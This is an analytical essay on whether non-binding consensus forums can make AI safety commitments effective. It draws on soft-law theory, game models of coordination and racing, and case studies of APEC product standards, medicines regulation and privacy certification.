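# Can Soft Consensus Forums Produce Meaningful International AI Safety Commitments?

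## What soft consensus forums are and how to tell whether they work

A soft consensus forum is a standing body or a series of summits whose members decide by consensus and issue texts with no legal force. Consensus means that no member objects, and there is usually no vote. Examples include the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), where 21 economies around the Pacific discuss trade, and the Basel Committee, where central banks and bank supervisors agree on how much capital banks should hold. Since 2023, governments have also held soft consensus summits on artificial intelligence, starting at Bletchley Park in England, and leading AI companies have made safety pledges alongside them.

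Those pledges concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer might promise to test a new model for severe risks before release. It might also name a risk threshold, a level of capability or risk at which it will add safeguards or halt. A government might promise to fund a testing institute and share its findings. No international court can hear a complaint about a broken promise of this kind. The question of whether such promises can still change behavior arose in other fields long before AI, and scholars have argued for more than thirty years about how to tell.

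Some other bodies resemble soft consensus forums but have different powers or members. A treaty body gets its powers from a treaty that its members have ratified, and it may be able to rule against a member. A regulator acts under a statute and can fine a firm or take its product off the market. An industry association is made up of companies, and its codes apply only to those that join. Company pledges at a government summit are a borderline case, because firms make the promises but governments convene the meeting.

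Requiring consensus can weaken even a treaty-based body. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty, a dispute panel's ruling took effect only if every member, including the loser, accepted it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) report in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that members used sanctions only once in GATT's history. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over in 1995, reversed the consensus rule, so a ruling stood unless every member rejected it.

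### Obligation, precision and delegation

Non-binding agreements range from vague communiqués to technical standards specified to the millimetre. The usual way to classify them comes from *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane, Snidal and colleagues, 2000), which scores an agreement on obligation, precision and delegation, each as a matter of degree.

Obligation is how far a rule legally binds its parties. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War settlement between East and West that included human rights provisions, was explicitly not legally binding. Precision is how unambiguously a rule defines the conduct it requires. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer was a binding treaty, but it committed its parties to little beyond general cooperation. Delegation is how much authority outsiders have to interpret the rules, apply them and settle disputes. The 1963 treaty against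 nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it gives outsiders almost no authority.

Abbott and colleagues place a range of arrangements on the three scales, in simplified form:

| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) | high | high | high |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | high | high | low |
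| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | high | low | low |
| Agenda 21, the 1992 Rio plan on environment and development | low | high | moderate |
| Helsinki Final Act; technical standards | low | high | low |
| Group of 7 | low | low | low |

Soft consensus forums belong in the lower half of the table, and governments have to place them there deliberately. *The Concept of Legalization* notes in a footnote that significant agreements between states count as legally binding unless the parties indicate otherwise.

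Governments use the combination in the Helsinki row for coordination standards, which everyone has reason to follow as long as others do. They also use it where a legal duty would be politically impossible. These two very different situations can produce documents that look the same, which matters a good deal for AI.

Scholars disagree about the term "soft law." Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, describe legal positivists who consider it a contradiction because law is binding by definition. Rational-choice scholars reply that even "binding" is an exaggeration when applied to agreements between states, though the word still signals how serious a promise is. The broad definition is the most useful for comparing forums. It covers written international commitments that are not legally binding, or that are weak in obligation, precision or delegation.

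None of the three scales measures how strict a rule is or whether anyone follows it. A non-binding declaration can have the same content as a treaty, and a vague rule can constrain people more than a precise one. *The Concept of Legalization* gives the example of drivers who normally go 50 miles an hour. A limit of 55 wouldn't change how they drive, but "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40.

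### From text to conduct

A forum can succeed at three levels: its members agree on a text, national rules change, and conduct changes. Success at the first level does not guarantee success at the others. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of a promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent. Governments make the promise, but power stations and cars produce most of the gas. After signing, a government has to pass a law or decree, write detailed regulations and then enforce them against people who took no part in the negotiations. That takes money and technical judgement as well as political will.

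Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. The main exporters of nuclear technology had agreed not to sell sensitive equipment to states without nuclear weapons, and had written the agreement into their national export controls. International inspectors in Iraq nevertheless found that its weapons programme had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where one would expect export controls to be strongest. Countries' national rules may also become more alike, which is convergence, while the firms subject to them change their behaviour little.

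Even when parties comply with an agreement, they can fail to solve the problem it addresses. Chayes and Chayes mention the whaling convention, whose parties kept fully to their quotas while the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

### Compliance and effect

Compliance is conduct that matches a commitment, for whatever reason. Effect is the part of that conduct that would not have happened without the commitment. If a government promises to do what it would have done anyway, it will comply, but the promise will have no effect.

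The debate over how much compliance shows about whether an agreement works began with an optimistic assumption from Chayes and Chayes, that states generally tend to keep their agreements. They acknowledge that nobody can prove this assumption or its opposite statistically. They argue that officials follow existing rules because reassessing every one takes a lot of effort. They add that governments negotiate at length to make a treaty fit their interests and feel some obligation to it afterwards.

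On this account, a state that falls short is seldom cheating deliberately. The wording may be ambiguous, the state may lack the capacity to do what it promised, or the change may need more time. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damage the ozone layer. Most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. If most breaches are like this, clearer wording and assistance will do more good than punishment.

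Three years later, Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance is high but disputed what it proves. They compare it to a school board member checking whether a 75 percent cut in rehearsals has hurt her district's orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at concerts in her district and in one that made no cuts, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She doesn't realize that her own orchestras have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to join, so high compliance may show only that they committed to little. Compliance rates leave out an agreement's depth, which is the difference between what it requires and what its members would have done anyway.

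SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, fits the complaint. It required cuts in launchers and bombers, but Downs and colleagues calculate that it allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The United States never ratified it, but *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) recounts that both sides voluntarily kept to its rules for several years. Someone counting breaches would call that a triumph for non-binding commitments, but the two sides had not planned to do much of what the treaty prohibited.

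The sceptics' argument also has weaknesses. They admit that three arms agreements from the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without any provision for enforcement, but discount them because the Soviet system was collapsing. That reason is less convincing for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

The 1985 ozone convention contained no cuts, the 1987 Montreal Protocol provided for a 50 percent cut in CFC use, and by June 1990 the parties had agreed to a complete phase-out. This history is also awkward for Downs and colleagues, who cite economists who concluded that the protocol mostly wrote down reductions polluters were already prepared to make. Chayes and Chayes see a common pattern in which governments start with modest duties and raise them as they gain experience. A shallow first agreement may therefore be worth more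 than its immediate effect, but it may also stay shallow permanently, and there is no way to tell which when it is signed.

### Two small games

How much enforcement an agreement needs depends on what its members stand to gain by leaving it. Two small games make the difference exact.

In a coordination problem, everyone gains from choosing the same rule, and once they have, no one gains by leaving it. Suppose countries A and B must each pick a type of electrical plug. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

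| | B picks type 1 | B picks type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A picks type 1** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A picks type 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose A and B agree on type 1. B would have preferred type 2, but switching alone would reduce B's payoff from 1 to 0, just as it would reduce A's from 2 to 0. The agreement therefore holds without inspectors or penalties.

Talking is still worth something. If the two countries choose separately and each randomises as game theory prescribes here, picking its own favourite two times in three, they match only four times in nine and each gets an average payoff of 2/3. With an agreement, even the country that accepts the other's favourite gets 1.

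Reaching the agreement is the hard part, as the different electrical plugs used around the world show. Shaffer and Pollack argue that when powerful states disagree over who gains, they take their case to whichever forum favours them and use soft texts to undermine each other's rules. They trace this through the long dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food.

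In a cooperation problem, everyone gains from joint restraint, but each party gains more by breaking it while the others comply. Here A and B are two countries, or two companies, that can each either restrain themselves or race.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A therefore gets 1 more by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained.

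If others detect a racer with probability *p*, and detection brings a penalty *L*, racing against a partner who restrains is worth 4 − *pL* on average, while restraint is worth 3. The penalty therefore deters racing only if *pL* is greater than 1. With a nine-in-ten chance of detection, a penalty slightly above 1.1 is enough. With a one-in-ten chance, it has to exceed 10, and if nobody can see the breach, no penalty is large enough.

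*L* can include consequences other than a fine. Guzman and Meyer name three that a state faces when it breaches a commitment to another state: a worse reputation, retaliation, and the loss of the other side's compliance. Breaching a soft commitment has these consequences too, but they are smaller, other things being equal.

Oil tankers are a real example. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the limit or more. In 1978, governments began to require separate ballast tanks, which inspectors can check in port. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Scholars in the Chayes camp credit the openness of the new system, while Downs and colleagues credit detention. The change raised both *p* and *L*, so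 we can't tell from this case which one improved compliance.

Repeating the game can replace an outside penalty. Suppose two sides play the racing game repeatedly, and each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction *d* of the same payoff now. Both follow the grim strategy, showing restraint until the other side races and then racing in every later round. Permanent restraint brings 3 in each round, which is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. Racing first brings 4 in that round and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good as racing when *d* is at least one third.

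That result assumes that each side sees every breach. If a breach is detected only with probability *p*, the required weight rises to 1/(1 + 2*p*), which is one half when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.83 when *p* is 0.1. The result also assumes that there will be later rounds and that they will matter to both sides. A developer that expects one burst of racing to give it an irreversible lead has little reason to give later rounds a weight of one third, or any weight. The number of players matters too. Guzman and Meyer doubt that all the members of a large environmental agreement would stop complying because one small country had cheated.

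Deeper agreements are harder to enforce. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a tariff model in which each side starts at 100 percent and values the next round at 0.95 times the current one. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. Even permanent retaliation cannot deter cheating when the cut is more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The figures depend on the payoffs they assumed, so only the general pattern applies to other fields.

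### Why governments choose soft law

If penalties help, it is odd that governments so often choose the weaker form. Guzman and Meyer offer four explanations and say that none covers every case.

Soft agreements are most plainly useful for coordination. When no party will want to leave, a treaty adds little, and officials who know the subject can conclude a soft text without a long approval process. For example, under the Paris Memorandum on Port State Control, 27 members have harmonised their inspections of visiting ships to make sure the ships obey binding conventions on pollution and safety. A soft agreement can therefore help enforce a binding one.

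Another explanation, which they call loss avoidance, is that governments choose soft texts to limit the losses that follow a breach. A party that breaches a domestic contract pays damages to the other party. Between states, a damaged reputation or a round of retaliation hurts one or both sides and compensates nobody. A treaty deters more breaches than a soft text, but the breaches that still happen cause greater losses. Governments choose the soft text when they expect those extra losses to outweigh the benefit of the extra deterrence.

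Soft law also makes it easier for a state to change a rule by openly breaking it. Guzman and Meyer call this delegation, in a different sense from the one above, because members in effect leave it to a leading state to revise the rules. The guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, then 45 exporting states, ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. The United States negotiated a deal with India anyway in 2005 and 2006, and in September 2008 the group allowed the trade. This arrangement suits fields where rules may become outdated, where renegotiation may fail, and where one state or a few can set a new standard that others will follow. AI seems to meet at least the first condition. The drawback is that soft law also makes it easier for states to break rules simply to cheat.

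The last explanation is what they call international common law, the non-binding interpretations that courts and international organisations place on binding rules. When the International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 on a dispute between Nicaragua and the United States, its judgment bound only those two countries, but it has since shaped how other governments read the law of self-defence. This route works only where there is already a binding rule to interpret.

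Guzman and Meyer share the view that a state should also be able to get stricter content in return for agreeing to leave a text non-binding. If they are right, a soft text could contain stricter commitments than any treaty the same governments would sign. That is a serious point in favour of soft forums, but the racing game still applies, because a member can gain more by quietly dropping a stricter commitment.

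Members may not know whether they are in a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma, the standard name for the racing game, because they cannot observe each other's payoffs. Guzman and Meyer note that states sometimes prefer a formal treaty for this reason, in case what looks like coordination turns out to be a prisoner's dilemma. AI commitments seem to include both kinds. A common format for reporting incidents resembles the plug, a coordination game. A promise to hold back a finished model at a risk threshold, while a competitor may be about to release its own, looks much more like the race. Sharing test methods could be coordination and sharing embarrassing test results a prisoner's dilemma, even if both appear in the same paragraph of a communiqué. So the question for each case, and then for each AI commitment, is whether a member could have gained by leaving once the others had joined,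 and whether the others would have noticed.

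## Product standards and medicines: APEC and the international standards bodies

Safety standards for electrical appliances are nearly as pure a coordination problem as the choice of plug, so a soft consensus forum should handle them well. APEC has been working on them since 1994, and has had far more success getting its members to write similar rules than getting them to trust one another's tests.

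APEC began in 1989 and has 21 members, which it calls economies because Hong Kong and Taiwan (as Chinese Taipei) take part alongside states. No APEC treaty obliges them to act. They agree on texts by consensus, and each then decides whether and when to act on them. Members that want to go further can form a "pathfinder" group, as some did for APEC's privacy certification. Under guidelines from 2004, a pathfinder group needs at least six participants and should aim for more than eleven by 2006.

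In 1994 ministers endorsed a declaration on standards and set up a Sub-Committee on Standards and Conformance to carry it out. *Blueprint APEC SCSC* (Vallina and Nuñez, 2005) describes the sub-committee's first ten years. The account is fairly candid, although Vallina had chaired the sub-committee. The 1995 programme aimed mainly to align members' national standards with international ones and to have their regulators recognise one another's conformity assessment, meaning the tests, inspections and certificates that manufacturers use to show that a product meets the rules.

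Most of the international standards come from two bodies in Geneva. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical goods, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most other industries. Their members are national standards organisations, whose experts draft texts in committees, seek consensus and then vote. Many developing economies lack the staff or money to take part. A finished standard is voluntary until a regulator writes it into law or a large buyer insists on it.

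### Aligning the standards

The sub-committee began with 80 standards. Half concerned appliances such as televisions and refrigerators, and the rest covered rubber gloves, condoms, industrial machinery and food labels. By 2000 it had added another 203, mostly on electrical safety. Developed economies had until 2000 to align with the first list, and developing economies had until 2005. Most of the additions had later deadlines. Each economy reports its own progress in a Voluntary Action Plan, as a percentage calculated with an agreed formula, and Japan compiles the reports.

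In 2004, ten economies reported complete alignment with the first list and five reported between 75 and 95 percent. The other six did not report that year. The United States had last reported in 2001, when it put its alignment at 83 percent on the first list and 13 percent on the additions. Mexico's figures from 2002 were 36 and 21 percent. Papua New Guinea and Russia had never reported.

APEC then took up a list of 168 IEC standards. Drake and Bayhaqi (2011), in *Reducing Trade Transaction Costs*, found that 12 economies reported alignment with it in 2006 and 16 in 2010, while the lowest alignment score rose from 55 to 91 percent. The number reporting complete alignment with the television safety standard rose from 10 to 15, and the share of television imports it covered rose from 14.9 percent in 2006 to 94.5 percent in 2009. But this share weights economies by the value of their imports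 and leaves out those that did not answer, so one or two large markets could account for most of the increase.

It is hard to infer an effect from these percentages, partly because the economies grade themselves. The sub-committee also considered the feasibility of alignment when it chose its priority areas, so the percentages may partly reflect easy targets. Downs and colleagues made the same complaint about school orchestras that switched to easier music. APEC had also set two indicators for exporters' costs, and Drake and Bayhaqi proposed surveying exporters about them. Members discouraged the survey, citing confidentiality and the difficulty of collecting the data.

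The indirect measures are inconclusive. International test certificates for televisions stayed at around 3,000 a year while alignment with international standards was rising, although certificates for electrical products as a whole increased considerably. Exports grew until the financial crisis, but in line with the world trend.

More recent evidence is thinner. APEC's *Developing Indicators to Assess the Strength of Standards and Conformance Infrastructure* (2018) rates overall alignment as strong and finds developed economies more active in the bodies that write the standards. APEC's *Convenors Report and Inputs for 2020 CTI Annual Report to Ministers* (2020) mentions a survey of 55 standards without giving rates. A twelfth round, on renewable energy, began in late 2023. *出席2024年APEC標準及符合性次級委員會第1次會議* (魏, 陳 and colleagues, 2024), a trip report by officials from Chinese Taipei, records that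 11 economies proposed 121 standards and 12 voted to settle on 50, so little more than half the membership took part at each stage.

The sub-committee still had about 45 active or newly endorsed projects in 2025, according to APEC's *Sub-Committee on Standards and Conformance*. Members also discussed standards for AI that year.

### Recognising one another's tests

Aligned standards save a manufacturer little if every importing country tests the product again. In 1999 the sub-committee therefore endorsed APEC's *Mutual Recognition Arrangement on Conformity Assessment of Electrical and Electronic Equipment*, which applies where a participant's own rules require testing or third-party assessment of new equipment. Economies can join in three stages.

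Suppose a Malaysian firm wants to sell kettles in Singapore. Part I gives the firm Singapore's legal requirements in a standard format. Under Part II, a laboratory that Malaysia has designated can test the kettle, and Singapore accepts the report without testing again. If Singapore requires a certificate as well, the firm still has to get one there, because Malaysia has not joined Part III. An Australian firm could get its certificate at home, because Australia and Singapore have both joined all three parts.

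The first column of figures below comes from Vallina and Nuñez and the others from APEC's *Electrical and Electronic Equipment Standards*.

| Part | What a participant does | Members in 2005 | Members now | Last to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Publishes its requirements in a common format | 16 | 18 | 2011 |
| II | Accepts test reports from designated laboratories | 3 | 5 | 2007 |
| III | Accepts certificates from designated certification bodies | 3 | 4 | 2007 |

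China, Japan and Korea participate only in Part I, and the United States, Canada and Mexico participate in none of the three parts. Parts II and III are pathfinder initiatives, but neither has reached the six participants that the guidelines require. Even the information exchanged under Part I is out of date. Ten of its 18 participants last updated their entries in 2015 or earlier, including New Zealand and Viet Nam, which last did so in 2006.

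When the committee that oversees the arrangement met in Lima in August 2024, only 11 economies took part, seven of them online. 劉, 李 and colleagues (2024), another group of officials from Chinese Taipei, reported in *出席2024年APEC標準及符合性次級委員會第2次會議及相關研討會* that this was fewer than the committee's rules required. APEC's *Project Summary Report* (2025) describes a household appliance project that was still dealing with trade barriers from differing testing and certification procedures 26 years after the arrangement began. In its outline of that work, APEC points out that one economy may accept a supplier's own declaration for a product that another considers high-risk and admits only with certification.

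Vallina and Nuñez trace much of the trouble to regulators, whom trade officials had not involved early enough. Many regulators did not accept results from foreign laboratories, and some economies found even Part I difficult. An online system for suppliers' declarations stalled because regulators would not back it. Progress on food was no better. By 2005, seven economies had joined the general arrangement on food products, and six had expressed interest in the version for particular food sectors, but none had formally applied to join it.

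Incentives explain why regulators adopt common standards more readily than they accept foreign tests better than any lack of goodwill does. A regulator that adopts an IEC standard gives up little control, since it can still test imports itself. Once it accepts foreign tests, it depends on laboratories that it does not supervise and that may be paid by the exporters they test. If a faulty kettle burns down a house, the public will blame the domestic regulator. A lax laboratory also helps its own country's exporters, and importers may not notice for years. Recognizing foreign tests is therefore partly a cooperation problem in which cheating is hard to detect, even when agreeing on the standard is purely a coordination problem. Similarly, two governments might agree on a format for reporting AI model tests long before either would accept the other's results in place of its own.

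The IEC's certification system has spread further than Part II. IECEE's *Taking conformity assessment further* (2019) describes a scheme in which a manufacturer tests each type of product once and the other participating bodies recognise the result. Thirteen APEC economies belonged to it in 2005, when Part II had three. One reason may be that the scheme leaves each country more control. A certificate can cover a particular country's special requirements, and each national certification body still awards its own mark. In 2005 the sub-committee chose the standards behind this scheme as its next alignment priority, so in practice APEC was supporting a system that others ran.

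APEC can also make recognition less risky by helping laboratories improve. Thailand led a project in which 19 laboratories from eight economies ran comparison tests on internet-connected devices. 劉 and colleagues report that the results differed mainly because of limitations in the laboratories' equipment, which is useful to know before accepting a laboratory's test report. Chayes and Chayes would recommend helping laboratories find such problems.

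### The treaty behind the voluntary standards

Voluntary standards acquire legal weight through the WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which has bound WTO members since 1995. Under Article 2.4, where a relevant international standard exists or is nearly finished, a member "shall" use it as a basis for its technical regulations, which are mandatory rules for products. A member may depart from the standard if following it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate objective, for example because of the country's climate, geography or a fundamental technological problem. A member that follows the standard for a recognised purpose such as safety gets a presumption in its favour if another member complains.

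In 2002, Peru used a voluntary international food standard to win a WTO case against the European Union. The EU allowed only one species of fish to be sold as "sardines", while the standard let other species carry the name with a qualifying word. Peru exported one of those species, and it won because the EU had not based its rule on the standard. The appeal judges added that an international standard could count under WTO rules even if the body that issued it had not adopted it by consensus.

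The duty to accept foreign tests is weaker. Members must do so "whenever possible", and only if they are satisfied that the other country's procedures give equivalent assurance. The agreement only encourages them to negotiate mutual recognition. Under Article 9.1, which Drake and Bayhaqi quote, they must adopt international systems of conformity assessment "wherever practicable".

APEC's record fits the same pattern, with high alignment where the treaty is firm and little recognition where it is loose. But the payoffs vary in the same way, so the pattern does not show whether the treaty's firmness or the payoffs explain the difference.

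The returns from 2001 are a rough test of whether alignment depended on WTO membership. Viet Nam, which did not join the WTO until 2007, reported 100 percent alignment with APEC's first list and 89 percent with the additions. The United States, which the treaty had bound from the start, reported 83 percent and 13 percent. Membership was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for close alignment. But Viet Nam was already negotiating to join and may have been preparing its laws for the treaty.

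Another explanation for the American figures is that American industry relies heavily on private standards bodies such as ASTM International. According to 劉 and colleagues, ASTM's vice-president told an APEC conference in 2024 that its standards meet the WTO's principles for international standards. The agreement does not list the bodies that qualify, so a government can follow a rival standard and argue that it has kept its promise.

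The other motive is exports. From 2006, APEC members sold one another more than $1 trillion of electrical goods a year, and they accounted for about two-thirds of world exports of these goods. A Vietnamese manufacturer gains from building to its customers' standard whether or not APEC has listed that standard. Drake and Bayhaqi note that importers and retailers use IEC standards and certificates even where the law does not require them. A country with a huge home market has less reason to switch, because foreign firms will adapt to its standards to sell there. In the plug game, such a country can often hold out for its favourite type.

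The treaty and trade together probably account for most of the alignment. Kang (2025), in *Global Standards, Local Impact*, gives the sub-committee more credit, placing it at the forefront of harmonisation for three decades, but Kang was writing as its chair. The lists, deadlines and training may well have sped up alignment, especially for small administrations that would otherwise have had to decide which of thousands of standards to work on first, but APEC did not collect the data needed to measure by how much.

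### Medicines

Drug regulators have gone further, helped by two bodies that APEC did not create. Regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan founded one of them, now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in 1990. It has issued dozens of guidelines on how to show that a medicine is safe, effective and well made, as well as a common format for applications to sell one. An expert group drafts each guideline by consensus, regulators put the draft out for comment, and the regulatory members adopt the final version. Each regulator then writes the guideline into national rules or guidance by its own procedures.

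No treaty compels regulators to implement ICH guidelines, but a regulator that applies for ICH membership must already have implemented three basic ones, on stability testing, the manufacture of active ingredients and the conduct of clinical trials. It takes on others after it joins.

The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) does similar work for factory inspections. It grew out of a binding treaty, the Pharmaceutical Inspection Convention of 1970. In the 1990s European law prevented the convention's EU members from admitting new countries on their own, so the inspectorates set up a non-binding scheme beside it in 1995. Its members agree on a common guide to good manufacturing practice and train inspectors together. Before a new authority can join, inspectors from existing members examine how it works, including on site, and they can re-examine it later. This process verifies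 the authority's work without a treaty and addresses the weakness that held up the recognition of electrical tests.

APEC contributes through its Regulatory Harmonization Steering Committee, which it founded in 2008. The committee encourages members to adopt guidelines from ICH and similar bodies rather than writing its own, and it runs training centres for regulators. *APEC Members See Increased Regulatory Convergence* (Brennan, 2019) reports on a survey the committee published in August 2019 of how practice had changed since 2008.

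| APEC economies, out of 21, that ... | 2008 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| belong to ICH | 2 | 7 |
| take part in PIC/S | 4 | 13 |
| share information with other regulators | 16 | 19 |
| share certificates of good manufacturing practice | 15 | 17 |
| let one licence cover several manufacturing sites | 9 | 13 |
| have mutual recognition agreements | 10 | 12 |

The entry conditions make the first two rows more meaningful than a count of signatures. A regulator cannot join ICH by endorsing a communiqué. Still, much of the rise from two to seven came from a change in ICH's own membership rules. In 2008 its only members from APEC were the United States and Japan, because membership was still largely limited to its founders. ICH opened full membership to other regulators in 2015, and by 2019 Canada, Korea, China, Singapore and Chinese Taipei had joined. APEC's training may have helped some of them qualify,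 but they could not have joined without the reform.

The indicators count economies that have joined a body or adopted a practice. They do not show whether reviewers apply the guidelines, how long approvals take or whether patients get medicines sooner. An economy with one recognition agreement counts the same as an economy with ten. Mutual recognition, which spares factories repeated inspections, spread much more slowly than membership of PIC/S, whose members may use one another's inspection reports but do not have to.

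Singapore shows how non-binding and binding cooperation can work together. Its regulator joined PIC/S in 2000, which gave it common inspection standards with Australia, another member. In February 2001 the two countries signed an agreement with treaty status that requires each to accept the other's conclusions about drug factories and to supply inspection reports within 30 days.

APEC (2025) announced updated survey results on 8 October 2025, describing them as "measurable progress" but giving no figures. It planned a follow-up survey for 2026. It also credited convergence with faster access to medicines and lower costs. These outcomes matter most, but none of the 2019 indicators measured approval times or prices.

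The need for consensus also delayed agreement on the committee's own future. The APEC forum it had belonged to closed in 2022, and the committee needed new terms of reference to continue under the standards sub-committee. 魏 and colleagues report that in February 2024 China asked for more time to study the draft terms, although the United States thought they already reflected members' comments. All 21 economies agreed the following month.

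### From "should" to "shall"

APEC can most directly claim to have prepared the way for binding law in services such as banking, engineering and architecture. In November 2018 its members endorsed non-binding principles on how governments should license and regulate the firms and professionals who provide these services, while a group of WTO members was negotiating binding rules on the same subject. Sandoval's *Study on APEC's Non-Binding Principles for Domestic Regulation of the Services Sector* compared the two texts before the WTO talks ended. The WTO draft fully covered 16 of APEC's 19 paragraphs, partly covered two more and omitted only the one on business names, and much of the difference between the texts was in their verbs.

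| Subject | APEC principles | WTO draft |
|---|---|---|
| Processing of applications | "should ensure" | "shall ensure" |
| Technical standards | "should encourage" | "shall encourage" |
| Development of new measures | "should ensure" | "shall ensure" |

Suppose an architect applies for a licence abroad and the authorities mishandle the application. Under the APEC text, the host government has disregarded a recommendation, and the main penalty is that its neighbours think less of it. Under the WTO text, the architect's government can bring a formal dispute if the host has accepted the rules for architecture. Changing "should encourage" to "shall encourage" adds much less, because a government can encourage something without achieving it. The draft also softened its rules on financial services by adding "to the extent practicable". In December 2021, 67 WTO members concluded the talks, and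 the rules bind the members that have written them into their WTO commitments.

The APEC text applies to all general measures that affect trade in services, whereas the WTO rules cover only licensing, qualifications and technical standards. This breadth fits the view, which Guzman and Meyer share, that governments will agree to more when the text does not bind them. The CPTPP, a trade treaty among 11 Pacific countries, fits that view less well. All 11 belong to APEC, and their treaty covers all 19 paragraphs in binding form and goes further than APEC on transparency.

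Sandoval's claim of a "pollination effect" from APEC to the WTO and other trade agreements is doubtful given the dates. The WTO group announced its initiative in December 2017 and the CPTPP countries signed in March 2018, months before APEC endorsed its principles. Many of the same governments were working on all three texts, so ideas could have travelled in any direction. The United States government also paid for and guided the study, and one of its stated goals was to demonstrate APEC's influence.

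A later treaty makes a better test. In November 2020, 12 APEC economies joined Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar in signing the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP). Sandoval found that it left out four of APEC's 19 paragraphs. Two were on transparency, one would have had licences take effect without undue delay, and one would have spared applicants from approaching several authorities for one permit. The three countries outside APEC may have objected to these paragraphs, but the other 12 had all agreed in 2018 that governments should do these things, and they signed a treaty that did not require them.

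## Data flows: privacy principles, voluntary certification and European law

A government that lets its citizens' bank or medical records go abroad takes much the same risk as a regulator that accepts a foreign laboratory's safety test of a kettle. Several governments around the Pacific have tried to manage that risk with shared principles and a voluntary certificate for companies. The European Union has instead used law, backed by the size of its market.

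### The principles of 1980

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that decides by consensus, adopted its Privacy Guidelines in September 1980. Several members had recently passed privacy laws, raising concern that these would block the movement of data between countries. The Guidelines are not binding. They set out eight principles for handling personal data, covering limits on collection, accuracy, stated purpose, limits on use, security, openness, individuals' rights over their records, and accountability. They also ask members not to restrict the flow of data to any other member that substantially observes the principles.

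Suppose a shop takes a customer's address to deliver a sofa. It should state that purpose by the time it collects the address, and keep the address accurate and secure. It should not pass the address to an insurer for marketing unless the customer consents or a law allows it. The customer can ask to see the record and challenge any mistakes.

The OECD's *The Evolving Privacy Landscape* (2011), a review of the first thirty years, traces these principles into later national laws.

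| Law | Debt to the Guidelines | Changes and additions |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1988 | 11 principles taken directly from them | Rules on anonymity, identifiers and transfers abroad, added in 2001 |
| New Zealand, 1993 | 12 principles, four of which expand on collection and purpose | A principle on unique identifiers |
| Canada, in force 2001 | Ten principles from a code that used the Guidelines as its starting point | Separate consent principle; right to challenge a company's compliance |
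| Japan, 2003 | All the OECD principles | Only for businesses holding data on more than 5,000 people |

In Australia, the resemblance arose partly because Michael Kirby, who headed the law reform commission that worked on privacy before the 1988 act, had also chaired the OECD's drafting group.

It is harder to say what these countries would have done without the Guidelines. More than a third of the OECD's 24 members already had privacy laws by 1980. An American government committee had published similar "fair information practices" in 1973. The Council of Europe had adopted resolutions on the subject in 1973 and 1974, and Kirby's group drew on the European work. Later legislators could have found much the same ideas elsewhere, so the Guidelines may mainly have given them a convenient text.

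In 2019 the OECD asked governments about its privacy Guidelines. According to the OECD's *Report on the Implementation of the Recommendation of the Council* (2021), 21 of the 31 that replied called the Guidelines a useful reference for national policy, and many said they had originally modelled their laws on them. Iceland, Lithuania, Norway and Switzerland said they now look to European instruments. The governments were describing their own motives to the organisation that wrote the Guidelines, so their answers are better evidence that they knew the Guidelines than that the Guidelines had an effect.

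In its 2011 review, the OECD admitted that the Guidelines had less success with the free flow of data. Similarly, APEC members aligned their standards for electrical goods but would not accept one another's tests.

### A certificate for companies

APEC ministers endorsed a Privacy Framework in November 2004, and APEC completed it in 2005. It has nine principles, which draw heavily on the OECD's and include one on preventing harm. In 2011 APEC turned the framework into a certification scheme, the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR). The scheme certifies companies, so governments can take part without all adopting the same law.

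An economy that wants to join must have a privacy authority that belongs to the enforcement network and can enforce the scheme's rules under domestic law. To issue certificates at home, it also needs an "accountability agent", a private firm or public body approved to certify companies. A company fills in a questionnaire covering 50 requirements and sends it to the agent with supporting documents. The agent checks the answers against the documents, may ask for changes, and then issues the certificate. The agent also handles complaints and can refer a serious breach to the national authority.

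Joining is voluntary, but a company that makes the promise can face legal action over it. In 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Very Incognito Technologies, a maker of hand-held vaporisers whose privacy policy falsely claimed that it took part in the scheme. The FTC didn't need a privacy treaty to do this, because American law already prohibits companies from deceiving consumers. The same kind of law could make a safety pledge partly enforceable if an AI company advertises it to customers.

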